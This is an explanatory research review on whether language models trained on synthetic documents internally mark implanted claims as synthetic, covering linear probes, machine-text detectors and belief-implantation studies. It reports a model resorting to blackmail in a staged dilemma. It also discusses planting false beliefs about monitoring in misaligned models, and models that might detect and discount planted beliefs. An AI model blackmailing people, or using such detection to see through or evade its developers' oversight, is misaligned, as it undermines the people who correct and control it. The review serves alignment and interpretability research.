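# Testing whether a trained language model internally separates synthetic from natural training text

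## What is being tested, and the background needed to follow it

Large language models learn most of what they know from natural text, meaning web pages, books and other writing that people produced for their own purposes. Developers increasingly add synthetic text, which another language model writes as training data, and some of it imitates ordinary web pages. Anyone can read such a document and judge whether it looks machine-written, but it is harder to find out whether a model trained on both kinds of text carries internal information that distinguishes what it learned from each.

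In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 40,000 generated documents that all give 450 °F, instead of the usual 350 °F, as the standard temperature for baking a cake. The invented advice also includes using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. In one transcript, the trained model used 450 °F in a rough estimate as if it were common knowledge.

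Now suppose an auditor receives this model without its training data. When asked, the model usually says that cakes should bake at 450 °F, a claim it learned from generated articles. It also says that the capital of France is Paris, which it learned from the web. The auditor wants to know whether anything inside the model differs between the two claims.

### Recognition, origin and disbelief

It is easy to run three questions together here, and they need different experiments.

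In a text recognition test, the model is given a generated baking article to read and tested on whether it can tell the article from a real one. The model can read the article throughout the test, so it may succeed using only the article's style.

A learned origin signal is information about a claim's source that remains in the model when the training article is not in the prompt. To test for one, the auditor gives the model only a bare statement such as "cakes bake at 450 °F", in wording that doesn't resemble the training documents, and checks whether the model's internal state still indicates that the claim came from synthetic text.

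A model disbelieves a claim when it internally represents the claim as false. It might repeat the 450 °F figure and still represent it much as it represents the false claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada.

Any one of these can occur without the others. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how machine-generated a sample of the training documents looked. It rated the documents for most of the facts as highly synthetic, but training on those documents still changed its answers. Either the model does not take a document's realism into account during training, or it does and this barely affects what it learns.

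A model can also represent where a claim came from without disbelieving it. A developer can train a model on 40,000 generated documents about something true. If the model then represents that fact a little differently from facts it learned from the web, the difference reveals the fact's origin but gives no reason to doubt it. Slocum and colleagues note that the documents in their own experiments may leave quirks behind, for instance because generated text uses words in different proportions, and that a classifier can exploit a quirk that has nothing to do with belief. A model can also disbelieve a claim for reasons unrelated to its origin. It may reject the 450 °F figure because many web recipes contradict it, and it would do so just as readily if a person had written all 40,000 articles by hand.

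This creates a problem for the obvious experiment, which compares implanted false claims with true claims from the web. (An implanted fact is any claim, true or false, that a model learned from documents generated to teach it.) The two groups differ in both truth and origin, so a classifier that separates them could be detecting either. A clean test of origin also needs true claims that the model learned from synthetic text and, ideally, false claims that it learned from natural text, such as common misconceptions.

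### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers. Slocum and colleagues took activations from layer 35 at the last token of a statement. They used the last token because the model has by then processed everything before it.

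A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of those numbers. The most common version is logistic regression. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$ and $b$ is a constant. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability across a set of examples. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given activation lies.

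The same formula tests for a learned origin signal if $y=1$ means "this fact came from synthetic text", and gives a truth probe if $y=1$ means "this statement is true". Most of the published work uses truth probes.

An even simpler method is to use the difference between the average activations of true statements and of false statements as $w$. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, building their probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect English–Spanish translations. The probe then classified statements about cities and about the sizes of numbers with an average accuracy of 0.95, which is some evidence that it detects something about truth and not only about translation.

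Probes overfit very easily. A probe with 8,192 weights and 200 training examples can perfectly separate almost any labelling, even one assigned by coin flips, so its accuracy on those examples doesn't show that it has found a real signal. The useful measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples the probe never trained on. But if sentences about cakes appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by detecting baking. An auditor who wants a general signal therefore has to hold out whole facts, for example by training the probe on sentences about gravity, golf and concrete and testing it on sentences about cakes.

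When the two classes are the same size, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, called the chance level. Accuracy is misleading when the classes are unequal, because if 90% of the statements come from natural text, a probe that labels every statement "natural" is 90% accurate. Many papers therefore report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic example scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one. For example, if two synthetic facts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two natural facts score 0.7 and 0.2, the synthetic fact scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The chance level for AUC is 0.5 whatever the class sizes. An AUC well below 0.5 means the probe separates the classes but with the labels reversed.

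Results from small test sets can be due to chance. A probe that gets 24 of 40 held-out facts right has an accuracy of 60%, but coin flips would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To show use, an experimenter has to intervene on the activations. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Marks and colleagues did this for truth. They shifted activations along the probe's direction, and this changed how the model evaluated statements. A probe that performs at chance rules out only a direction that could be found at that layer with that amount of data. The information may still be at another layer, or in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

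### How synthetic document finetuning works

Most of the evidence on learned origin comes from models that went through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which means further training on many model-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, described the pipeline in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues adapted it later that year. The generation works as follows:

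1. The researchers write a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds. For cakes it supplies the temperature, the frozen butter and some reasons why professionals bake this way.
2. They distil it into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms document types that might plausibly mention it, such as news articles, textbooks or academic papers.
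4. The model expands each type into specific document ideas.
5. It drafts several documents for each idea.
6. It criticises and rewrites every draft to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

Wang and colleagues at first credited the rewriting step with a large gain. In June 2025 they reported that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the drafts had never received the universe context, so the rewriting had been correcting flaws the bug caused. With the bug fixed, the step gives a more modest benefit.

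Slocum and colleagues started with poor drafts, some with placeholders instead of names, and revised them with different goals in mind. Making the drafts consistent with the universe context and having them state the claim directly made the model adopt the claim much more strongly. Making them more realistic had far less effect. People who use SDF to change what a model says therefore have little reason to perfect the documents' realism, and the existing corpora are probably much less natural than what a determined developer could produce.

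Slocum and colleagues put a short tag, DOCTAG, at the start of each synthetic document and mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection of web text. They also masked the tag during training. A model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it, with a penalty, called the loss, for poor predictions. Masking removes the tag's own tokens from the loss. The tag is still part of the model's input, so the model can learn what tends to follow it, but it is not trained to produce the tag. Together, the tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

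The tag appears on every synthetic document and on no web page, so it perfectly labels where each training document came from. If an audit finds that a model trained on this data has learned an origin signal, the tag may have helped create it. The result therefore may not hold for models trained on untagged documents.

Documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them total about 20 million tokens, a small amount for language model training. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, costs about $80 per fact. The model being trained usually begins to learn the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

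How fully a model adopts a false claim depends on how plausible the claim was initially. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims in four classes, with nine in the egregious class and five in each of the other three.

| Class | What the model's earlier training data hold | Example of an implanted claim |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Nothing that contradicts it, since the event is too recent | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
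| Before knowledge cutoff | Reports of the real event, which the claim contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic knowledge that plainly contradicts it | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

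The cake claim belongs to the egregious class, though some readers may find it less absurd than a new law of gravity. The classes are heuristics, and Slocum and colleagues also tried a direct measure. Before training, they gave the model questions with one true and one false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. This probability predicted fairly well how firmly the model would hold the claim after training, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most of their tests.

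Plausibility matters for the question of origin because it affects how much natural text contradicts the synthetic documents. No natural text contradicts the claim about Indonesia in 2025. Many recipes on the web contradict the cake claim, so a probe trained on it may be detecting that conflict rather than the text's synthetic origin. Slocum and colleagues' probes detected implausible implanted facts much more often than plausible ones.

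### Current uses, and the limits of checking the text

By 2026, researchers were also using this kind of training to shape how AI models behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) state in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic aligns its Claude models partly through SDF. The documents discuss Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to think and behave, and include openly fictional stories about AI systems that act well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a staged dilemma from 65% to 19%. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers that describe a Gemini with the traits they wanted.

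The general name for this practice is alignment midtraining, because it usually comes after a model's main training on web text and before its training as a chat assistant. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tried it with up to a billion tokens. They based their methods on public descriptions and warn that frontier companies' methods may differ.

Researchers also use SDF to build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw or habit so that others can practise detecting it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one built from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, using 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, and no DOCTAG.

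A learned origin signal would hurt some of these uses more than others. The constitution documents don't depend on the model mistaking them for web pages. But Wang and colleagues also propose giving a misaligned model false beliefs about how closely its developers monitor it, or false beliefs that lead it to expose itself. These plans fail if the model can tell which of its beliefs someone planted. Slocum and colleagues similarly worry that a sufficiently capable model that has read about SDF could treat the traces of synthetic training as a hint that a claim is false. For model organisms, the signal could distort research results, because detection becomes artificially easy if the planted knowledge stands out for reasons unrelated to the planted flaw.

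A developer who worries about this will naturally start by showing the documents to people or to a classifier before training and discarding whatever looks generated. The Gemini work shows that such a check can miss patterns that only appear across documents. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was underspecified, so they wrote chat examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable in isolation, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". The team then built a tool that scans whole batches for recurring patterns. This improves on reading documents one by one, but it still depends on a language model detecting the pattern.

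Finding out whether a model internally separates synthetic from natural text requires testing the trained model, because inspecting the text isn't enough. Even if the wording of the synthetic documents had no detectable pattern, the model could still separate them by when and how often a claim appeared in training. The cake model was trained on tens of thousands of documents containing the 450 °F claim in one short, late stretch, whereas its earlier knowledge of baking came from pages scattered across a web corpus. An article can also be obviously machine-written and still teach a claim that the model stores like any other, so a pattern in the text doesn't prove that the model holds a trace of it. There are also formal limits on what any check of the text can certify.

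## Probes that separate machine-written from human-written text as a model reads it

Text recognition is the easiest of these properties to test, because the passage is in the prompt and the experimenter knows who wrote it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who want to catch machine-written essays and reviews, so their passages are not training data. They use a language model only as a reader and keep its weights fixed, or frozen. The basic experiment has five steps:

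1. Collect passages written by people and by language models, ideally in pairs on the same subject. A web article about sponge cakes would go with a generated article about sponge cakes.
2. Run every passage through the frozen model and record the activations at each layer.
3. Reduce each passage to one vector per layer, either by keeping only the last token's activation or by averaging over tokens (mean pooling).
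4. Fit a linear probe to some of the passages.
5. Test it on the remaining passages, and then on subject areas (domains) and text-writing models (generators) that it never trained on.

The last step matters most because it rules out a probe that detects only features specific to one generator or one kind of text.

### How well linear probes work

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, ran this experiment mainly on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They compressed each layer's activations to 100 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then fitted a logistic regression to the last token's compressed activations at each layer and averaged the scores across layers.

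They used four collections of passages, each with four subsets, and took 1,500 passages from each subset for training and 500 for testing. To measure transfer, they trained on one subset and tested on the other three in the same collection. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, as a detector. The table gives the range of AUCs across subsets.

| Collection | What differs between subsets | Probe, same subset | Probe, new subset | RoBERTa, new subset |
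|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Domain, such as news or Reddit posts | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.78–0.91 |
| MultiSocial | Language (English, German, Russian, Chinese) | 0.92–0.96 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.64–0.85 |
| RAID | Generator | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91–0.97 |
| TSM-Bench | Wikipedia writing task | 0.90–0.98 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.74–0.85 |

The transfer between languages is the most striking result, because a probe that relied on English words that models use often could not work on Chinese posts. The lowest transfer score, 0.81, comes from a task in which a model extends a paragraph that a person began, so the passage contains both human and machine text.

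Machine-written and human-written text overlap in the first layer, and a probe on that layer alone reached an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.63 on TSM-Bench. The AUC then rose steeply until about layer 5 for familiar subsets and layer 10 for new ones, and stayed roughly level afterwards, with some loss in the final layers on new subsets. Early layers mostly represent surface features of text, so much of the signal is probably about wording rather than deeper content.

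The probes came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 labelled passages, which is good evidence that the signal is strong. They also partly succeeded on very short texts, with an AUC of 0.85 on scientific abstracts cut to 25 characters and 0.97 at 125 characters. The model being probed does not have to be very capable, since replacing Llama-3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the AUC by at most 0.04 on TSM-Bench.

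### Why a straight line is enough

Quaremba and colleagues also tried nonlinear probes, which did worse the more complex they were. To explain why a linear probe suffices, they measured the shape of the two clouds of activations. One of their measures is anisotropy, the share of all variation that lies along the single strongest direction:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

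Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the amount of variation along the $i$-th direction, with the directions ordered from strongest to weakest. Another measure, effective rank, roughly counts the directions in use. It is 4 if the variation spreads evenly over four directions and 1 if it all lies along one. Machine-written passages had higher anisotropy than human ones in most middle and later layers, and a lower effective rank. Two further measures, entropy and intrinsic dimension, also indicated that the activations vary in fewer ways across machine-written passages than across human ones.

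I think this explanation is incomplete, because a narrow cloud of points can sit in the middle of a wide one, and then no linear probe could separate them.

The averages of the two clouds must also differ, and in these data they do. In most DetectRL domains, the line from the human average to the machine average points in broadly the same direction. The probes' own directions were closely aligned within a collection and moderately aligned across collections. Quaremba and colleagues do not claim a universal "machine-written" direction, because many other properties of the texts could contribute to the shared direction.

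The probe was trained with only two labels, but its score also rose with the amount of AI editing in a human text. A training document that a model has partly rewritten may therefore score between human-written and machine-written text.

### Projecting onto a direction, and widening the gap

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RepreGuard*, find their direction without fitting a classifier. For each pair of passages, they subtract the human passage's activations from the machine passage's. At each layer $l$ they then use PCA to extract the main direction $P_l$ in these differences. The score of a passage $T$ with $n$ tokens is its average projection over all tokens and all $L$ layers:

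$$s(T) = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l(t_j)\cdot P_l$$

where $h_l(t_j)$ is the activation of the $j$-th token at layer $l$. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader and 512 training pairs, the average AUC was 0.963 on familiar generators and 0.935 on unfamiliar ones. The same word tended to score higher in a machine-written passage than in a human one, so the score reflects the preceding context and not just a list of suspicious words.

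Chen and colleagues found that activations for the two kinds of text look much alike over roughly the first 20 tokens, and in layers 1 to 11, before they diverge. Yet Quaremba and colleagues got 0.85 from 25 characters, which is only about six tokens. The results seem to conflict probably because Chen and colleagues compared average activation levels, which can hide a small difference that a fitted probe picks up. For an auditor testing bare statements of about ten tokens, style is still a confound, though a weaker one than in whole documents.

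Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, change the activations to make the classes easier to separate. They add one learned vector $v$ to every token's activation at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B and let the later layers run as usual. They then average the final quarter of the tokens over the last eight layers and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector $f_v(x)$ for passage $x$. The score is

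$$s(x) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\cdot f_v(x)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average directions of machine and human passages. Training adjusts $v$ to push the two classes apart. Although $v$ is the same for every passage, the later layers transform it differently depending on the text. In a check with Llama-3-8B, steering moved human passages by −1.67 along the separating direction on average, and machine passages by +0.39.

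Steering improves only slightly on ordinary probes. On documents in which a model had revised every sentence, logistic regression on the unsteered activations reached an AUC of 0.96 for unfamiliar generators, compared with 0.97 with steering. When the model had revised about half the sentences, the AUC was 0.87 without steering and 0.90 with it. The unsteered results matter more for understanding what a model learns, because a model training on the document doesn't compute a gap that appears only after someone adds $v$.

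Both teams also tried other models as the reader, and the results varied a lot. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, Chen and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance. Liang and Li got 0.82 from the same model on texts from the same benchmark, so the model did hold information that separates the two kinds of text, which the first method failed to detect. An auditor who gets a null result from one kind of probe should try another before concluding anything about the model.

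Most of these experiments use text from generators such as GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and Llama 2, which are much older than the models that write synthetic documents today. Liang and Li ran a harder test by training detectors on text from Gemini 2.5 Flash and testing them on text from GPT-5.4. Their own detector reached an AUC of 0.90, and Chen and colleagues' method reached 0.76. When they trained their detector on GPT-5.4's text instead, it reached 0.99. This suggests that newer text is still separable, but that a detector works better when it is trained on text from the generator it will be tested on.

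### What rewriting hides

In synthetic document finetuning, a model rewrites every draft before training, so it matters whether rewriting removes the signal. Armstrong (2026) gives the clearest numbers in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, for the related task of identifying which of seven language models wrote a passage about financial risk. Armstrong's classifiers work on the text itself, without activations from the models that wrote it. The main one counts words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones.

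This classifier identified the right generator for 98.7% of the original passages. After another model translated them into a second language and back, accuracy was still 96.7%. It fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Guessing would give about 14%.

Despite these figures, a further experiment suggests that the generator's traces survive rewriting, though in a form that a classifier may not learn to use from original passages alone. A second classifier, based on short character sequences, identified the generator for only 51% of paraphrases and 49% of style rewrites when trained only on originals. After Armstrong added rewritten passages to its training data, it identified the generator for 99.8% and 99.3%, respectively.

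Separating machine from human text was even easier, with an AUC above 0.9999 after every kind of rewrite. This may be because a language model did the rewriting, so the result was still machine-written. The task may also have been easier because the human passages were extracts from company filings and the generated ones were summaries, so a classifier could succeed by telling extracts from summaries.

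Detectors that use activations show a similar dependence on their training data. When Liang and Li tested detectors on text that had been through a polishing rewrite, AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.82 for their own detector and from 0.97 to 0.84 for Chen and colleagues'. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of human passages, Liang and Li's detector caught 24% of machine passages, down from 97%. Quaremba and colleagues' probes scored above 0.999 on paraphrased text, but they had also been trained on paraphrased text. An auditor should therefore fit the probe to finished documents from the same pipeline that produced the training data. If a general-purpose detector fails on those documents, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't separate synthetic from natural text.

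### Available during training, but not necessarily stored

A model computes activations for a document in the same way during training as it does in these experiments, so information about whether a machine wrote the document is available when the model learns from it. This is a modest finding, because the information is already in the text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared human and AI-written German texts and kept all versions of the same original together when splitting the data, so that no probe could succeed by recognising a topic. The probes separated the human and AI texts well, but so did simple classifiers that only count word sequences.

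Whether training stores this information along with the content is a separate question, and the arithmetic of a single layer helps to show why. Suppose the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. One step of training changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta x^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Now split the input into $x = c + m$, where $c$ represents the content (cakes and oven temperatures) and $m$ represents the machine-written style. When the model later receives a different input $x'$, the change in weights adds

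$$\Delta W x' = -\eta\,\delta\,(c\cdot x' + m\cdot x')$$

to the layer's output. A plainly worded question about cakes shares the content but not the style, so $m\cdot x'$ is close to zero. The question still triggers the correction $-\delta$, which is what the model learned from the document, but $m$ doesn't come back with it. The style affected when the new knowledge is triggered, and left no label on it.

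The text's origin could still influence the model through $\delta$, which depends on the words the model was trying to predict. If those words were typical of machine writing, the correction pushes the output towards such writing, and a question about cakes might then produce activations that resemble those for machine-written prose. Training slightly favours this, because if every article that gives 450 °F is synthetic, the topic helps to predict the style of the words that follow. The benefit is small because the article's own text reveals its style after a few sentences. A real network has many layers and is trained over thousands of steps, so this sketch can't settle how much of the signal survives. It does show that a perfect text recognition score is possible even if the model has learned no origin signal.

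A high probe score also does not show that a model uses the information. In the six model families that Laubrock tested, the models' own answers about authorship did not reflect what probes could read from their activations. In some models, however, a direction of this kind can influence answers. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes a direction built from paired human and model-written texts. Adding it to the activations made the model claim or deny that it had written a passage.

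Testing whether a model's behaviour depends on such a direction is harder. The usual method is to remove the direction and check whether behaviour changes, but *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives evidence that self-recognition is spread over several partly redundant features. No single linear probe captures most of the signal, although the features together control whether the model claims authorship. Removing one direction may therefore change little, because the others still carry the information.

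### Running the same probe before and after training

An auditor learns more by running the probe both before and after the model trains on synthetic documents. The first measurement shows how well the model could already distinguish machine-written from human-written text, and any change after that is due to training. Comparing this change with the change in a control model trained on the same amount of natural text shows how much of it is due to the synthetic documents in particular.

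The auditor can run this test in two ways. Applying the original probe to the new activations shows whether the old direction still works, and fitting a new probe after training shows whether any linear probe can still recover the information. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the model still encodes the information, but in a different direction. It also helps to compare documents from the training set with unseen documents by the same generator. A change that appears only for the training documents suggests memorisation, while a change for both suggests that the model now represents the generator's style differently.

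In a similar test, Chen and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on a million machine-written texts and measured their detector's performance at checkpoints. Its average AUC barely changed, from 0.948 to 0.947, but the share of machine passages it caught at a very strict false-alarm threshold fell from 81% to 74%. Heavy exposure to machine-written text thus left the overall separation intact but weakened it somewhat for the hardest cases.

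Many of these scores also start near 1.00, so tests on whole documents would not show whether training sharpened the distinction. Short passages, closely matched pairs or partly edited texts leave more room for scores to rise.

Even a well-designed comparison of probes before and after training can miss a change in how the model uses what it represents. Laubrock fine-tuned a model on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. The labelled examples improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages and reversed its answers on chat messages, yet the results of probes on the passages themselves changed little.

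The comparison also includes the document in the prompt both before and after training. Training could attach an origin signal to the claim about 450 °F without changing how the model represents a baking article while reading it, and the probe's score would then stay the same.

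## Probing facts that were learned from synthetic documents

Although they were studying belief, Slocum and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on claims whose training documents are no longer in the prompt. They tested whether a model that has gone through SDF represents an implanted claim the way it represents true ones.

The study used two kinds of truth probe. A standard probe learns to separate true from false statements using ordinary facts only. An adversarial probe is also trained on implanted facts, with the false ones labelled false, so it can use any direction in the activations that distinguishes them from true statements. The standard probe classified most implanted false claims as true, but the adversarial probe detected most of them.

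### The standard truth probe

Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe on activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, after the model had learned the implanted fact. The probe's training data were 200 true and false answers to questions built from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real entities into 14 categories such as company, artist and plant. In each example, the user describes an entity, for instance by saying that Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a Colombian airline, and offers two categories. The assistant's reply names one of them, and the example counts as true if that category is correct.

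After checking that the probe also worked on other collections of simple statements, the researchers applied it to the implanted facts. For each fact, they had 40 questions with two options, one matching the implanted claim and the other matching the real-world fact, called the reference. Attaching each option to the question gives one false statement and one true statement. For cakes, the false statement gives a baking temperature of 450 °F and the true one gives 350 °F.

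An inverted classification occurs when the probe gets both statements wrong, so that it classes 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false. The implanted belief rate is the share of the $N$ questions on which this happens:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,p(\text{implanted}_i) > \tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{ and }\ p(\text{reference}_i) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule is fairly strict because it requires both errors. A probe that guessed at random would have a rate of 25%. A probe that classed every statement as true would have a rate of zero, so a high rate can't come from training that only pushes all statements towards "true".

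The rate was high for most implanted facts, including events before and after the knowledge cutoff and subtle technical claims. The main exceptions were the most egregious claims. The probe now classed the real fact as false, so SDF changed how the model represented the real fact as well as the implanted one.

An inverted classification is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model treats implanted claims as true, because it can occur without the model having learned anything and for a claim that the model drops under pressure. Slocum and colleagues got similar results from a model that had never trained on the claims and only had a persuasive system prompt asserting them. That model often gave up the claim when another model argued against it. They also used a system prompt to tell models that they had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. This lowered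 the probe's agreement with the claim more for prompted models than for models trained on synthetic documents.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper about probing models in deceptive contexts, suggests that a below-chance score on a truth probe doesn't by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth. In ordinary probe training data, the true answer is also the answer the context calls for, so the probe may have learned to detect what the context calls for instead of what is true. The same caution applies to an inverted classification, which is also a below-chance result. The probe might class 450 °F as true only because the model is now disposed to give that answer.

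A truth probe doesn't automatically follow whatever a model says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe to score statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The finetuned models took on the character's identity in 98% of answers, but the scores of false claims that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. The inversions after SDF therefore probably reflect more than a change in output, even if they don't show belief.

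The result also depends on the format of the question. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice items with ordinary chat exchanges, the probe classified the implanted claims as true less often. It also classified many of those claims as true in the original model, before they were implanted, so its scores on chat text are hard to interpret.

### Separating truth from origin

This table lays out the four combinations of truth and origin that a test can compare.

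| | Learned from synthetic text | Learned from natural text |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A real fact taught through generated documents | Paris is the capital of France |
| **False** | Cakes bake at 450 °F | A common misconception that the model picked up from the web |

The standard probe trains on ordinary facts, without any synthetic ones. Slocum and colleagues then tested it on pairs that contrast a false synthetic claim with a true natural one. Such a test can show which side of an existing truth direction the synthetic claim falls on, but it doesn't search for a direction that encodes origin. Suppose that SDF adds a vector $o$ to the activation $h$ of every claim it teaches. The probe's weighted sum becomes

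$$w\cdot(h+o) = w\cdot h + w\cdot o$$

If $o$ is at right angles to the truth direction $w$, then $w\cdot o = 0$ and adding $o$ doesn't change the probe's score. Even if the model labeled every synthetic claim perfectly, the standard probe would not detect it.

The bottom right cell of the table also contains less than it appears to. The false statements in these probes' natural data are wrong answers to questions, such as calling an airline a plant, and the model never learned to accept them from any text. They are examples of claims the model rejects, so the data still lacks false claims that the model accepted from natural text, such as misconceptions from the web. Without such examples, a probe's results can't show whether an implanted claim stands out because it is synthetic or because it is a false claim that the model has accepted.

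### The adversarial probe

For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B because they had to implant many facts in one model. They taught it 20 false facts and 20 true facts through the same document pipeline, with 40,000 documents per fact, or 1.6 million in total. To save computation, they left out the ordinary web pages that they mixed into their other training runs. They also collected another 20 facts that they did not implant.

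They then trained linear probes on layer 15 to separate true from false statements. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the topic.

The implanted true facts serve as a control. Without them, every synthetic claim in the probe's training data would be false, so the probe could do well by detecting synthetic origin instead of truth. In a hypothetical case, the activations contain a perfect origin signal but no information about truth, and the probe classes a statement as false whenever synthetic documents taught it. Each fact contributes one true and one false statement.

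| Facts | True statements classed correctly | False statements classed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 implanted false facts | 20 | 20 |
| 20 implanted true facts | 0 | 0 |
| 20 facts not implanted | 20 | 0 |

The rule gets 60 of the 120 statements right, which is chance. Without the implanted true facts, it gets 60 of 80 right, or 75%. Including those facts as a control therefore removes any benefit from using origin alone. It also removes any benefit from detecting that a claim came late in training, because the implanted true and false facts both came late.

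Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the same reasoning to design training data in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They wanted a model to accept any claim that appears inside a special tag in its prompt. If the tag had contained only false claims, the model could have learned to associate it with falsehood, so they also included some true claims.

With the control in place, the adversarial probes detected most of the implanted false facts. They missed all of those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Slocum and colleagues interpret a high probe error rate as evidence that the model genuinely believes the claims, and a low one as evidence that its representations retain the real facts even if its answers don't show it.

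A repeat of the test left out the implanted true facts, so the probe could use synthetic origin as well as truth. The probe became better at detecting the false claims about events before the cutoff, though it still often classed two of the five as true. It also still classed all the claims about events after the cutoff as true.

| Plausibility class | Standard probe | Adversarial probe with implanted true facts | Adversarial probe without them |
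|---|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Mostly inverted | Missed all | Missed all |
| Before knowledge cutoff | Mostly inverted | Missed 3 of 5 | Improved, but 2 of 5 still often passed |
| Subtle | Mostly inverted | Detected | Detected |
| Egregious | Not inverted for the most extreme claims | Detected | Detected |

Claims about recent events unsurprisingly pass the test with the control, which makes a claim's origin useless to the probe. For example, one implanted claim was that Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024, when in fact the government fell. The model had read nothing about the real event, so apart from the claim's origin, it contained very little that could mark the claim as false.

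The test without the control is more informative about origin. The probe was trained on many other implanted claims, all synthetic and all labelled false, yet it did not classify the recent events as false. If SDF attached the same strong linear mark to every claim it implanted, the probe should have learned to detect that mark and classified the recent events as false too. This result is the best available evidence that synthetic training does not always leave such a uniform mark.

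This evidence is still indirect, because the probe was trained on the labels "true" and "false" rather than "natural" and "synthetic". It also had to reject ordinary wrong answers, which have nothing to do with synthetic documents. Most of its implanted examples conflicted with earlier knowledge, so it could classify them correctly by detecting that conflict, giving little weight to origin. A probe trained on origin labels would target any mark of synthetic origin directly and might detect a weaker one.

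Slocum and colleagues conclude from the improvement on earlier events that SDF leaves detectable traces of synthetic data. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The improvement concerns only five facts, and the number that still passed fell from three to two. Removing the control also removed a third of the facts in the probe's training data, which could itself have changed the probe's behaviour.

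For the recent events, Slocum and colleagues say they chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which those events did not happen. Yet three of the five descriptions on their list closely match what did happen, including the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025. The list may mistakenly give the real versions instead of the implanted ones. But if the training documents matched the list, a truth probe that classed those claims as true was right, and "missed all" overstates the result.

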